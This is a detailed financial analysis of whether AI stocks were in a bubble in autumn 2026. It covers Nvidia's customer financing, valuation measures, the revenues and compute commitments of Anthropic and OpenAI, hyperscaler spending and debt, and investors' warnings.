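Tunguz wrote in 2025 that Nvidia showed no evidence of manipulation. That remains true, but it is less reassuring now that news organisations have reported, in November 2026, that the SEC was investigating Nvidia's accounting. Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia faces accounting probe amid deepening turmoil* cites a *New York Times* report that the inquiry was at an early stage, and notes that it could end without charges.

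Nobody has established publicly that the SEC is looking at the customer deals. In *With Jensen Huang back as CEO*, Estrada (2026) describes separate questions about how Nvidia recorded its sales in Singapore. She also relays reports that Kress raised concerns internally in the spring about how Nvidia chose the AI start-ups whose loans it backed and how it valued the guarantees.

The valuation of guarantees is a weak spot in the accounts. If the reports are right, Nvidia's finance chief had doubts about this months before she defended the deals to investors in August. By the November earnings call she was promising to be "disciplined and selective in our support". This suggests that objections to the financing came from inside Nvidia as well as outside, but none of it resembles Lucent's secret agreements with its distributors.

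### Share prices and expected profits

The comparison of share prices that circulated most widely in October 2026 came from a Bloomberg report of 18 October, which Dong (2026) summarises in *Howard Marks: If Everyone Is Talking About a Bubble, It May Not Have Burst Yet*, a Chinese article for Wallstreetcn. The five largest technology companies in the S&P 500 traded at an average of about 23 times their expected earnings, compared with about 65 times for the top five a month before the market's peak in 2000.

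Every $100 invested buys about $1.50 of yearly profit at 65 times earnings and about $4.30 at 23 times. *When to leave the AI party*, published in February 2026 by Rathbones, another British wealth manager, took a similar view, judging American technology valuations to be far below their dot-com highs. It added that the youngest and least profitable companies had led the final stage of the dot-com boom, and that this was not happening in early 2026.

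Both figures depend on forecasts, and analysts in 2026 expected AI profits to keep growing quickly. Dong reports that the ratios for the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq 100 had fallen during the year because profit forecasts had risen faster than prices. The decline reflected growing optimism about earnings rather than growing caution.

Nvidia's results show how much of that optimism would have to be wrong before 2026 looked like 2000. In the October quarter, it made an operating profit of $77.5 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion, with operating expenses of only $9.2 billion. Suppose a company with those finances trades at 23 times earnings and, for simplicity, that its margins and expenses stay the same when sales fall.

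Kress expected a quarter of next year's business to come from AI developers that Nvidia was helping. If Nvidia lost all of those sales, its operating profit would fall by about 28%. At an unchanged share price, the ratio would rise from 23 to about 32, only half its 2000 level. If sales fell by 60%, as Lucent's did, profit would fall by about two thirds and the ratio would reach 70.

Circular financing alone probably isn't enough for Nvidia's shares to prove as overpriced as the technology leaders' shares were in 2000. The hyperscalers would also have to cut their spending, and Nvidia doesn't finance most of their purchases. This is a serious objection to treating the circular deals as the main danger. But the deals could still lead to such a cut if a developer's failure made hyperscalers doubt that AI would be profitable.

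Michael O'Rourke, chief market strategist at the brokerage JonesTrading, has another reason to distrust the lower ratio. He told Bloomberg that large technology companies were borrowing heavily to build data centres, and that valuations usually shrink when companies take on debt. Lenders are paid before shareholders, so each dollar of profit becomes riskier and investors pay less for it. On this view, a ratio of 23 partly reflects greater risk and doesn't show that the shares are cheap.

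O'Rourke also said that chipmakers were having to subsidise purchases of their own products that would not otherwise happen. That fits some of Nvidia's weaker customers, but it's too sweeping for a company that makes more than half its sales to hyperscalers.

### Ten years of past profits

The cyclically adjusted price-earnings ratio, or CAPE, divides share prices by average inflation-adjusted earnings over the previous ten years, so it doesn't rely on forecasts. The economist Robert Shiller popularised it to stop one unusually good or bad year from distorting the ratio. Dong gives a CAPE of about 41 for October 2026, 7% below the record of 44 set in 1999.

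The two measures can differ this much partly because they cover different companies. The comparison of 23 with 65 is for five technology giants, while the CAPE usually covers the whole S&P 500. But the measures would also differ for a single company whose profits had grown quickly.

A hypothetical company earned $100 last year, after its profits had risen by 10% a year for a decade. Its average annual profit over those ten years is about $68. Analysts expect $120 next year, and investors value the company at $2,500, which is 21 times expected profit but 37 times the ten-year average. The lower multiple suits an investor who believes the growth will last, but if profits fall back to their old average, that investor will have paid roughly 37 times profit.

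AI profits have been high for only a few years, and some of them depend on customers who are spending investors' and suppliers' money. The CAPE, which gives those years less weight, puts the market close to its most expensive level on record.

The CAPE can also make shares look more overvalued than they are, because it gives profits from 2017 the same weight as profits from 2026, although companies such as Nvidia have grown much larger since then. It is also a poor guide to timing. Rathbones calls valuations in general a "notoriously unreliable guide" to short-term performance. A high CAPE is better evidence of disappointing returns over the next decade than of an imminent crash.

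Dong also reports that Nvidia, Apple and Microsoft made up about 21% of the S&P 500, a share that nearly ten companies together held in October 1999. If all three halved in value, an index fund would lose more than 10% even if every other share held steady. A mistake about one or two companies would therefore cost an ordinary saver more than it would have in 1999. This concentration does not show whether the three are overpriced, and Apple has no part in the best-known circular deals.

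These figures were soon out of date. Tangermann (2026) reported in *The Federal Government Is Investigating Nvidia for “Accounting Issues”* that Nvidia's shares fell about 40% in the month to 20 November. If a share trading at 23 times expected earnings loses 40%, it trades at about 14 times until analysts lower their forecasts, so it looks cheapest when investors have stopped believing those forecasts.

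### Which likenesses matter

| Feature | Around 2000 | AI in autumn 2026 | Importance to the argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers' promises to customers | 24% of Lucent's revenue | Guarantees of 33% of Nvidia's revenue, mostly not yet in force | A real likeness, and it grows as the Ohio site opens |
| The supplier's own cash | Lucent had almost none coming in | Nvidia generates roughly $70 billion in six months | The main reason to expect Nvidia to survive a slump |
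| Rich customers | Phone companies cut their orders | Hyperscalers provide about half of sales | The most important likeness, because their orders could fall too |
| Use of what was built | Far more cable than traffic | Cloud companies report shortages | The most important difference, for as long as it lasts |
| False or empty sales | Some swaps, and fraud at Lucent | None shown, but the SEC is investigating | Minor unless the inquiry finds something |
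| Price against expected profit | About 65 for the top five | About 23 in October | Reassuring only if the forecasts hold |
| Price against ten years of profit | 44 | About 41 in October | Matters most to people investing for many years |

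## Whether customers' revenue can pay for the spending

The profit forecasts behind those share prices assume that AI users will eventually pay for the computing power AI needs. If they do, suppliers' money has only brought orders forward; otherwise, many of the chips sold in 2026 went to customers who couldn't afford them. Of the two largest AI developers, Anthropic had sales that covered nearly all its costs by the autumn of 2026, while OpenAI was spending about twice what it earned.

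### What users pay

OpenAI and Anthropic together took in about $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic's revenue was $16.96 billion, up from $1.38 billion a year earlier, according to the amended filing for its share sale, quoted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion, almost three times the figure a year earlier (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). OpenAI is still private, so its figures come from journalists who have spoken to investors or seen documents.

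The $27 billion is a rough total because OpenAI and Anthropic count revenue differently. When a cloud company sells access to their models, Anthropic counts the whole sale, while OpenAI sometimes counts only the part it receives. If a customer pays $100 and the cloud company keeps $20, Anthropic would report $100 of revenue and OpenAI might report $80.

In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic earned $26.3 billion, or 79% of its revenue, from businesses that pay by usage, and $6.9 billion from subscriptions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). More than 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 over the previous year, up from 950 a year earlier.

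Anthropic also reports "net revenue retention" of about 900%. This measure normally compares what existing customers pay now with what the same customers paid a year earlier, so Anthropic's established customers were spending about nine times as much. That is strong evidence that they found the product useful. It also means that much of the revenue comes from bills that have risen very quickly, and finance departments tend to scrutinize such increases.

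Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes this partly to stronger competition from OpenAI and expects growth to pick up again. Customers who switch between the two companies don't change the total demand for computing, so the companies' combined revenue is more useful here. Its growth slowed less over the same period, from roughly 75% to 48%.

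### What the developers lose

In 2025 OpenAI spent $34 billion against revenue of $13 billion, as Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*. Its overall loss was larger than that gap, at about $38.5 billion, according to the audited accounts that Zitron (2026) described in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*.

OpenAI's losses have since shrunk relative to its sales but grown in dollars. In the third quarter of 2026 it lost $10.9 billion on an adjusted basis, or about $13.5 billion including share-based pay. On the adjusted basis, it spent about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue, down from $2.50 in the second quarter, so revenue from customers covered a little less than half of its costs.

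OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, about 80% more than it had forecast, and another $40 billion in 2027. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) attributes these figures to people familiar with OpenAI's finances. In February, Nvidia agreed to invest $30 billion, which equals two thirds of the 2026 shortfall. OpenAI might have raised that money elsewhere, but it could not have paid for its current computing out of sales.

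Anthropic reported an operating loss of $567 million for the third quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second. It attributed the loss to $5 billion of computing capacity rented at short notice and a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations. Capacity rented at short notice costs much more than capacity under long contracts. Excluding share-based pay and the donation charge, its profit was 15% of revenue, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

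Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic has raised $141 billion from investors and still has $131 billion, so on net it has used only about $10 billion of their money. Commentators often include Anthropic in diagrams of circular deals because Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Nvidia have invested in it, but customers' payments have covered most of what it has bought so far. Its future capacity depends more on help from suppliers, such as Broadcom's guarantee of the debt on its leased chips.

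### What they have promised to pay

Anthropic has committed to $895.4 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. About half, $447.5 billion, falls due by the end of 2030, and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045. The company expects to pay another $150 billion to $175 billion under arrangements with no fixed price.

It could escape some of this, because about $213.8 billion relates to agreements with termination rights or unmet conditions. Such terms greatly reduce what Anthropic is committed to pay SpaceX. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, describes a contract to rent capacity for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. Payments from October 2026 would total $40 billion, but either side can cancel on 90 days' notice, so the firm commitment is less than $4 billion.

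Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, finds that Anthropic has seven large contracts for computing capacity worth $630 billion in total, and that it cannot cancel 70% of that sum even if it doesn't need the capacity. Anthropic's own customers, however, can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*.

OpenAI's obligations are harder to establish. In February it told investors to expect computing costs of around $600 billion, but a July presentation gave $856 billion, according to Stan's *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (2026). *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026), from Radar Digital, a less established site, put the commitments at $750 billion through 2030. The figures may differ partly because some count what OpenAI has signed for and others count what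 it plans to spend.

### How fast revenue has to grow

At last quarter's rate, Anthropic's revenue would be $67.8 billion a year. Its commitments for the twelve months from 30 September 2026 total $69.8 billion, so without growth they would exceed its revenue. That sum is probably part of the $447.5 billion due by the end of 2030. If so, the remaining payments average $116 billion a year.

Revenue also has to pay for staff and other costs. In the second quarter, when Anthropic made an operating profit, it spent 48 cents of each dollar of revenue on computing. If it needs to keep that share at about half, its yearly revenue would have to reach $232 billion, 3.4 times the current rate. Revenue would have to grow 51% a year to reach that level by the third quarter of 2029.

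The table shows what would happen if growth were half that, and if it kept fading.

| Growth after September 2026 | Yearly revenue by the third quarter of 2029 | Average commitments as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 51% a year | $232 billion | 50% |
| 25.5% a year | $134 billion | 87% |
| 23.5% in the next quarter, then halving every quarter | $105 billion | 111% |

If Anthropic grew at half the required rate, it would not reach $232 billion until early 2032. If the $69.8 billion is separate from the $447.5 billion, the average payment rises to about $138 billion and required growth rises to about 60% a year.

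Growth of 51% a year looks modest for a company that has just grown 47% in three months. At that quarterly pace, it would pass $232 billion within a year, and at half that pace, within eighteen months. But growth fell by two thirds between the second quarter and the third, so the last row of the table is plausible.

Anthropic could probably still pay its suppliers until 2030. At 25.5% growth, its revenue from October 2026 to the end of 2030 would total about $500 billion, leaving some $50 billion after the commitments. Its other costs were about $5 billion in the second quarter and would total $85 billion over the period at that rate, leaving a shortfall of about $35 billion. Anthropic had $146.6 billion of cash, investments and available credit in September and raised more than $100 billion by selling shares in November. Together, these are several times the shortfall, and they would also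 cover the shortfall of about $100 billion in the last row.

Slower growth at Anthropic is therefore a bigger threat to its suppliers' future orders, and so to their share prices, than to its existing contracts.

OpenAI has less room for a revenue shortfall. *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says 'enterprise run rate doubled'* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company expects revenue to triple from $35 billion in 2026 to about $105 billion in 2027, and still to use up $40 billion of cash. If revenue only doubled, to $70 billion, and spending stayed the same, OpenAI would need $75 billion from investors and lenders in 2027.

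The forecast for 2026 suggests that OpenAI's growth may already have slowed. Revenue in the first three quarters was roughly $22.4 billion, which leaves about $12.6 billion for the fourth. But OpenAI told investors that its revenue at the end of September was already running at about $50 billion a year, or $12.5 billion a quarter. Either the forecast is conservative or the company expects little growth in the fourth quarter. If fourth-quarter revenue matches the forecast, it would then have to grow by about 32% every quarter to reach $105 billion in 2027.

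Earlier press reports put OpenAI's annualised revenue about $20 billion higher than the documents later showed. Blake (2026), in *OpenAI Faces $20 Billion Annualized Revenue Gap*, attributes the difference to how people calculated the figure, not to a fall in sales. Annualised revenue is one month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a year, so it can mislead when revenue is changing this quickly.

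### What the cloud companies spend

The developers' computing bills become revenue for cloud companies. Google Cloud's revenue doubled to $30.7 billion in the third quarter, and Anthropic has promised it about $121.3 billion over the coming years. Google's parent, Alphabet, spends money from its cloud customers and other businesses on building more data centres, and chipmakers record part of that spending as sales.

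Each company in the chain is spending ahead of the revenue from its customers. Alphabet's capital expenditure in the third quarter was $51.4 billion, or about $1.67 for every dollar of cloud revenue, although some of that spending was for search and advertising.

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent about $410 billion on capital projects in 2025 (Tom's Hardware, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026, up 77%*, 2026). By July 2026, the expected total for 2026 was about $745 billion (Morales, *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure*, 2026). Fortune's October article *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026) lists plans of about $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta. Alphabet expects to spend more than $300 billion in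 2027, according to a Chinese report on its results (凤凰网, *Alphabet财报*, 2026).

At those rates the four companies are spending about $185 billion a quarter, nearly seven times what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from their users. This comparison overstates the gap, because a data centre built in 2026 will earn money for years and much of the spending supports the companies' own products. Spread over five years, one year's spending of $740 billion would cost $148 billion a year, against about $108 billion a year that users pay the two developers at the third-quarter rate. But the $148 billion excludes spending in other years, and the developers also have to pay their staff out of the $108 billion.

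Most of the capital expenditure therefore depends on money from older businesses, other cloud customers and lenders. Alphabet and Meta mainly sell advertising, so a weak advertising market could reduce orders for AI chips even if demand for AI held up.

### Three trillion dollars of commitments

In October 2026 Bloomberg counted more than $3 trillion of future spending commitments at Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. About $1.3 trillion of this is for leases that haven't started, and $1.9 trillion is for other orders (Stanciuc, 2026, *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion*). Alphabet has committed more than $1 trillion, nearly eight times as much as a year earlier, and Meta more than $800 billion.

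Some of the leases run for 30 years. A 30-year lease that costs $30 billion adds the full amount to the total but takes only $1 billion of cash a year. The total also includes things unrelated to data centres, such as Meta's consumer hardware and the content that Alphabet and Amazon license, but it leaves out existing leases and debt. The Chinese technology site ITHome notes that Microsoft's figures date from June.

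The count can't be compared with a year's revenue, but it shows that contracts get longer further up the supply chain. A business can stop paying Anthropic within weeks, Anthropic has committed to years of payments to cloud companies, and some of those companies have signed leases for decades. If demand fell, the companies with the longest contracts would be left with the unused buildings.

### Negative free cash flow and borrowing

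Alphabet, Meta and Oracle now have negative free cash flow. In the third quarter Alphabet's operations produced $42.3 billion in cash, about $9.1 billion less than its capital expenditure. Its shares fell nearly 13% the day after it reported these results. EconoTimes' *Alphabet Shares Slide Nearly 13% as Capital Spending Outpaces Cash Flow* (2026) links the fall to weak advertising revenue as well as to the spending.

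Alphabet sold $28.7 billion of debt and $12.4 billion of shares, far more than it needed to cover the gap. Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, calculates that Alphabet must spend another $63 billion to $73 billion in the fourth quarter to meet its plan for the year. If its operations produced the same cash as before, the shortfall would grow to between $21 billion and $31 billion. Its long-term debt was already nearly six times its level a year earlier.

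Alphabet still made a profit of $26.2 billion in the quarter and could cut its spending, so it isn't in danger of running out of money. But earlier defences of the AI boom relied on hyperscalers paying for data centres out of their own cash, which Alphabet and Meta no longer do. The Bank of England expected hyperscalers to issue $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, equal to about two fifths of the four companies' planned capital expenditure.

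Oracle was the first of the large companies whose free cash flow turned negative, and it expects to return to positive free cash flow in 2028. It plans to use supplier financing and advance payments from customers to reduce what it pays upfront, ITHome reports. Supplier financing would therefore spread from young companies to an established one.

### How reliable the demand is

Anthropic's short-term rentals are good evidence of real demand, because a company with spare capacity has no reason to pay a premium for another $5 billion worth. The growth in large customers and the doubling of Google Cloud's revenue also fit with a shortage.

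Falling prices make the revenue less secure. Between the second and third quarters, price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million. Without them it would have grown by about 52% instead of 47%, so the effect was small. OpenAI's growth came partly from "aggressive price cuts", according to Dina's summary of Bloomberg. If a developer halves its price, customers have to use twice as much for revenue to stay the same. The developer can sustain this only if its computing costs per task fall nearly as fast as its prices, and a contract signed at 2026 prices may stop it from benefiting when computing gets cheaper.

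Some employers have already limited how much AI their staff can use, as Barringer pointed out in July. Anthropic's third-quarter growth shows that these limits hadn't stopped the rise in spending by September. The limits may matter more once most large companies have adopted the tools, because growth will then depend on each customer spending more.

A harder problem is that some of the developers' customers are AI companies too. Suppose a start-up raises $50 million from investors, pays a developer $30 million to use its AI model and charges its own users only $10 million. No supplier has funded the start-up, but most of the developer's $30 million in revenue still comes from investors. If they stop funding the start-up, that revenue disappears. The same problem affects the cloud companies. Google Cloud's chief executive listed AI developers among the business's main sources of demand.

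The shortage also showed signs of easing by early December. A headline in The Information referred to unsold Nvidia servers and falling rental rates. Cheaper rentals would help Anthropic, which has been paying a premium for short-term capacity, but hurt neoclouds that borrowed assuming rents would not fall.

### Figures that would settle the question

A few figures would show much more clearly how much demand comes from outside the circle. Companies publish only some of them.

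| Figure | What it would show | What companies disclose |
|---|---|---|
| A developer's cash flow from operations | Whether customers cover its running costs | Anthropic reported $3.9 billion for the first half of 2026; OpenAI publishes no accounts |
| A developer's revenue from other AI companies | How much depends on investors' enthusiasm | Anthropic groups customers by size; OpenAI publishes nothing comparable |
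| A supplier's sales to companies it has funded | The largest amount of revenue that could be circular | Microsoft has disclosed its sales to OpenAI; Nvidia has given only a forecast for AI developers |
| Capacity that customers are paying to use | Whether new chips meet a shortage | Companies describe demand but rarely give a usage rate |

Anthropic's customer counts don't show where most of its revenue comes from. About 250 customers spent more than $10 million over the year, and more than 1,900 spent over $1 million. Even with smaller accounts included, the minimum revenue implied by these thresholds is only about $5 billion, while Anthropic took in $33 billion in nine months. A few very large customers could account for much of the rest, and it would matter a great deal whether they were banks or AI start-ups.

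Private contracts make it harder to judge whether customers' revenue can cover the spending. In July, before Anthropic published its accounts, capefearadvisors had to piece together Anthropic's obligations from other companies' filings. One deal with CoreWeave, reportedly worth $6.8 billion, appeared in a press release but in none of CoreWeave's SEC filings.

For now, the best public clue to whether a customer needed its supplier's money is how readily other investors will fund it. Anthropic raised more than $100 billion from its share sale in November, so it could clearly have paid for many chips without Nvidia's money. In early December, OpenAI was still trying to complete a $20 billion funding round, less than half the cash it expected to use up in 2026, and had given investors more time to decide. It might raise the money by accepting a valuation below the $1.25 trillion it was asking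 for. Until it does, the case that suppliers are creating demand is much stronger for OpenAI than for Anthropic.

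## The wider bubble debate of October 2026

Several investors better known than Brookes warned about AI shares in the week after his talk. Most worried about debt and interest rates, and hardly mentioned circular financing in their reported remarks. Share prices were at record highs at the time, which made the warnings newsworthy but also easy to ignore.

### Record prices and high interest rates

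The Nasdaq Composite, which covers nearly all the shares on the Nasdaq exchange, set a series of records from Friday 2 October, the day after Brookes spoke. It closed at 27,477 on Monday 5 October, according to Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Hits New Highs on AI Boom Optimism* (2026). On Tuesday 6 October the S&P 500 closed above 7,800 for the first time, and the Magnificent Seven were worth a record of roughly $25 trillion, as Randall (2026) reported in *S&P 500 closes above 7,800 for the first time*.

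Most other companies were doing much worse. On 6 October, fewer than half of the shares in the S&P 500 were trading above their 200-day moving average, which is a share's mean closing price over the last 200 trading days, or about nine and a half months. The proportion had been falling since August.

Larger companies count for more in an index, so it can set records while most of its members struggle. Suppose seven companies make up a third of an index of 500. If they rise by 10% while the other 493 fall by 3%, the index still gains about 1.3%.

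The weakness extended beyond the S&P 500. The Thai news site RYT9 reported in *Temasek Warns That a Stumble in AI Investment Could Be the Biggest Market Risk* (2026) that about half of the shares in the Russell 3000, which covers almost the whole American market, had fallen at least 20% from their June highs.

Interest rates were one reason. In September the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, raised its rate for the first time since 2023. By 5 October the yield on ten-year government bonds, the annual return from buying one and holding it to maturity, had reached 5.3%, close to its highest in two decades. High yields make borrowing more expensive for companies and give investors a safer alternative to shares.

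The large technology companies had seemed unaffected by higher interest rates and inflation. Dan Russo of Potomac Fund Management said their "fortresslike balance sheets" were holding up the market while those pressures hurt other shares. But Randall noted that all four hyperscalers were adding debt to build data centres.

Investors were also accepting a lower immediate return on technology shares than on government bonds. Expected profits at the five largest technology companies came to about 4.3% of their share prices, while the bonds paid 5.3%. That makes sense only if profits grow. In early October, forecasts compiled by the data company FactSet implied that S&P 500 companies' third-quarter profits would be 29.5% higher than a year earlier.

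### Temasek and Dalio in Singapore

On 7 October Rohit Sipahimalani, chief investment officer of Temasek, Singapore's state investment company, told the Milken Institute Asia Summit that "the biggest risk to the market is the AI narrative". He said safety problems or regulation might undo that narrative, as might users finding in 2027 that AI did not earn them enough to justify its cost. AsiaOne's *Existential threats join bubble fears as AI mood sobers at Singapore forums* (2026), a Reuters report, also quotes him as saying the narrative seemed "very strong" for now.

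He didn't expect a reversal soon. According to the Chinese financial site JRJ's *Hundred-Billion-Dollar Giant Warns of Two Major Market Risks for 2027* (2026), he also worried that persistent inflation would push bond yields high enough to make share prices fall.

Temasek's plans help to show what he meant. It owns stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, and intends to raise AI from about 6% of its portfolio to as much as 15% by 2031. Based on the portfolio's March 2026 value of about $405 billion, that would mean going from about $24 billion to as much as $61 billion. Temasek would be unlikely to do this if it expected a crash. But Sipahimalani wanted to increase the listed part of its AI investments from about half to 70% or 75%, because listed shares are easier to sell if the industry changes direction.

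Ray Dalio, who founded the hedge fund Bridgewater Associates, was much gloomier at the Forbes Global CEO Conference in the same city that day. He called AI a "classic bubble" and thought it would soon begin to burst. Tan (2026) reports in *AI bubble may burst soon amid financing concentration, rising rates* that Dalio's main reasons were the growing use of debt to invest in AI, the concentration of the market in a few companies, and pressure for interest rates to rise much further.

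Dalio's most distinctive argument was that wealth is different from money. "Everybody says 'I'm worth a billion dollars' but OK, try to spend that," he said, as quoted in Prokerala's *AI is a 'classic bubble' nearing burst* (2026). Shareholders have to find buyers with cash before they can spend what their shares are worth.

If a company has a billion shares and the last one sold for $100, its owners have $100 billion of wealth on paper. But if some of them suddenly need to sell 40 million shares, and the only willing buyers have $2 billion between them, the average price can't be more than $50. At that price, the owners who didn't sell are also half as rich on paper, even though only 4% of the shares changed hands. Dalio suggested that a wealth tax or rising interest rates could cause such a rush to sell.

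His argument also applies to Temasek's plan. Moving into listed shares helps one investor sell quickly, but not if all the others try to sell at the same time.

Dalio's point also applies to circular financing, although he isn't reported to have drawn the connection. Nvidia, for example, would have to find a buyer for its shareholdings before it could use the paper gains on them to honour a guarantee.

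Dalio had warned of an AI bubble before, so his October warning is a weaker guide to timing than the word "close" implies. He also conceded that rising rates had not yet done visible damage. Russo's comments and the weakness of smaller companies suggest that rates had done damage, but outside the AI companies Dalio was discussing.

### Novogratz and Klement

Michael Novogratz, founder of the digital-asset company Galaxy Digital, agreed with Dalio that AI was a bubble but drew the opposite lesson. *The S&P 500 Could Plunge to 5,000 by the End of Next Year*, a Chinese article (Bian, 2026), reports that at a conference that week he called it the biggest bubble of our lifetimes but said investors should still take part because he expected speculation to increase. His advice makes sense if investors can tell when to get out, but the available reports don't explain how he would know.

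Joachim Klement, head of market strategy at the London investment bank Panmure Liberum, made the most precise forecast. He told Bloomberg that he expected the bubble to burst in 2027 or 2028, which could cause the worst crash since the global financial crisis. He forecast that the S&P 500 would end 2027 at 5,000, 36% below its level in early October. That drop would be only slightly larger than its fall of about 34% in early 2020, when the Covid pandemic began.

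Klement said that building data centres had used up most of the hyperscalers' free cash flow, and that they would have to borrow just as debt was becoming prohibitively expensive (Mark, 2026, *New warning on AI stock crash*). If they cut their spending, chipmakers and other suppliers would earn less than analysts expect. Klement thought investors were watching only company earnings, especially those of technology companies, and would ignore other bad news as long as earnings held up.

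Kiplinger quotes analysts at Wells Fargo who put the consensus forecast for 2027 capital expenditure by the eight largest cloud companies at about $1.3 trillion, or 3.7% of American economic output. They compared this with the railway boom of the 1880s, which took more than 4% of output.

Negative free cash flow at Alphabet and Meta supported the first part of Klement's argument. There is less evidence that debt had become prohibitive for companies of that size, which were still selling huge amounts of bonds. Borrowing was much harder for CoreWeave than for Alphabet.

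In mid-September Klement had expected the S&P 500 to reach 8,300 by the end of 2027, but within about three weeks he cut his forecast by 40%. Nothing in the hyperscalers' finances changed that much in the meantime. His reasons deserve more attention than his number, which he seemed to treat cautiously himself. He admitted that he might be too early. He did not tell clients to sell immediately, but advised them to prepare and to become defensive if the S&P 500 fell below its 200-day average.

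Gil Luria, the analyst who in 2025 compared borrowing for data centres with the telecom boom, didn't think AI was in a bubble yet. The summary of his interview in BNN Bloomberg's *Existential threats join bubble fears as AI mood sobers at Singapore forums* (2026) gives two reasons: AI models were already useful enough to drive real economic activity, and companies such as Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta were cheap relative to their past valuations. The second reason depends on the same profit forecasts that Klement distrusted.

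### What fund managers told Bank of America

Bank of America's monthly survey of professional fund managers ran from October 2 to 8, almost exactly the week of the records and of the warnings in Singapore. It covered 161 managers, who together oversaw $453 billion.

About 45% of the managers expected an AI bubble in 2027 and 42% did not, according to JRJ's *Bank of America Survey* (2026). Yet they had bought more technology shares. The net overweight, the percentage of managers holding more than their benchmark minus the percentage holding less, rose from 30% to 37%, the highest since August 2020. JRJ reported that the managers also named global semiconductor shares as the most crowded trade, so they knew many others had made the same bet.

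Investors who believe in a bubble may still buy. A manager who expects trouble in 2027 may want to own the shares until then, as Novogratz recommended. Fund managers also risk losing clients if they stay out of a rising market. Jim Paulsen, a veteran strategist, told Bloomberg that giving up technology looked almost foolish because it kept outperforming. Brookes knew this problem from Quilter's cautious position in American shares.

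Bank of America also asks which unlikely but damaging event managers fear most. The answers changed a good deal during the autumn.

| | August | September | October | November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear an AI bubble most | 32% | 28% | 23% | 34% |
| Fear a disorderly rise in bond yields most | 27% | 33% | 31% | 13% |
| Net overweight in technology | Not reported | 30% | 37% | 12% |
| Cash as a share of portfolios | 3.5% | 3.9% | 3.9% | 3.6% |

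Investment Week's *Fund managers view spike in bond yields as biggest tail risk* (2026) reported that a spike in bond yields became the top-ranked risk in September. The later figures come mainly from the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Bank of America* (2026) and HedgeCo's *Fund Managers Cut Their Tech Overweight by the Most Since 2006* (2026). Fewer managers named an AI bubble as their greatest fear in October, when Brookes and Dalio were warning about AI, than in any of the other three months.

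The two fears overlap, however. In October about 37% of managers said they would move money from shares into bonds if the ten-year yield reached 6%, and about 19% had already begun. A rise from 5.3% to 6% could therefore trigger the kind of selling Dalio described. JRJ noted that borrowing by AI companies was adding to the pressure on yields, along with government borrowing and energy prices.

None of the reported questions dealt directly with circular financing. The closest was about where a credit crisis might begin. In September, 42% of managers chose the hyperscalers' AI spending and 25% chose government debt, Wallstreetcn reported. Those who chose AI spending were concerned about investment by the richest companies, not Nvidia's support for weaker ones.

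### The 5.5% fall in mid-October

The rise ended shortly after the survey closed. On 13 October the South Korean memory-chip makers Samsung and SK Hynix fell sharply, and Asian shares dropped to their lowest since August. By Friday 16 October the Nasdaq 100, an index of the largest non-financial companies listed on the Nasdaq exchange, had fallen 5.5% in a week.

Reporters mostly blamed the cost of borrowing. CoreWeave's shares had nearly doubled between January and early May, but that week's fall left them down for the year, and the yield on its bonds was rising, Bloomberg reported on 18 October. The Taiwanese news site Newtalk attributed the pressure on the bonds to higher interest rates and doubts about whether CoreWeave could repay its debts. American inflation had also risen from 3.4% in August to 3.7% in September, as EconoTimes' *Nasdaq-100 Falls 5.5%; Earlier Marks Memos Outline AI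 Debt Risks* (2026) noted, which made further rate rises more likely. Bloomberg suggested that talk of a bubble may itself have made investors nervous.

These explanations are plausible, but nobody can observe why thousands of investors sold. Journalists choose causes from the week's news after they know which way prices went.

Falls of this size are common in rising markets too, so this one can't show that the bubble was bursting, although some people took it as a sign that it was. The Nasdaq 100 had already fallen several times in 2026, once by 10%. In late June the Nasdaq was heading for its worst week in more than a year, as Fortune (2026) reported, and South Korea's main index had lost 10% within days of a record high. American shares then reached new highs in August and October.

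Suppose an observer initially thinks a bubble is as likely as not, which is close to the fund managers' split. Suppose also that a weekly fall of 5.5% occurs in nine out of ten years in which a bubble bursts, and in seven out of ten years in which none does. After seeing such a fall, the observer should raise the probability of a bubble from 50% to about 56%. These frequencies are invented, but any reasonable ones for a volatile index would lead to a similarly small change.

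A 5.5% fall doesn't correct a bubble either. Shares priced 50% above their value would still be about 42% too expensive afterwards. The recovery from June doesn't prove that prices were sound, since the Nasdaq also recovered from many falls before March 2000.

Higher interest rates appear to have caused October's fall, and they can lower share prices even if investors have estimated future profits perfectly. Evidence that AI users were spending less would weaken the case for the shares much more, but the fall didn't depend on any such evidence.

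### Marks on investors who worry about bubbles

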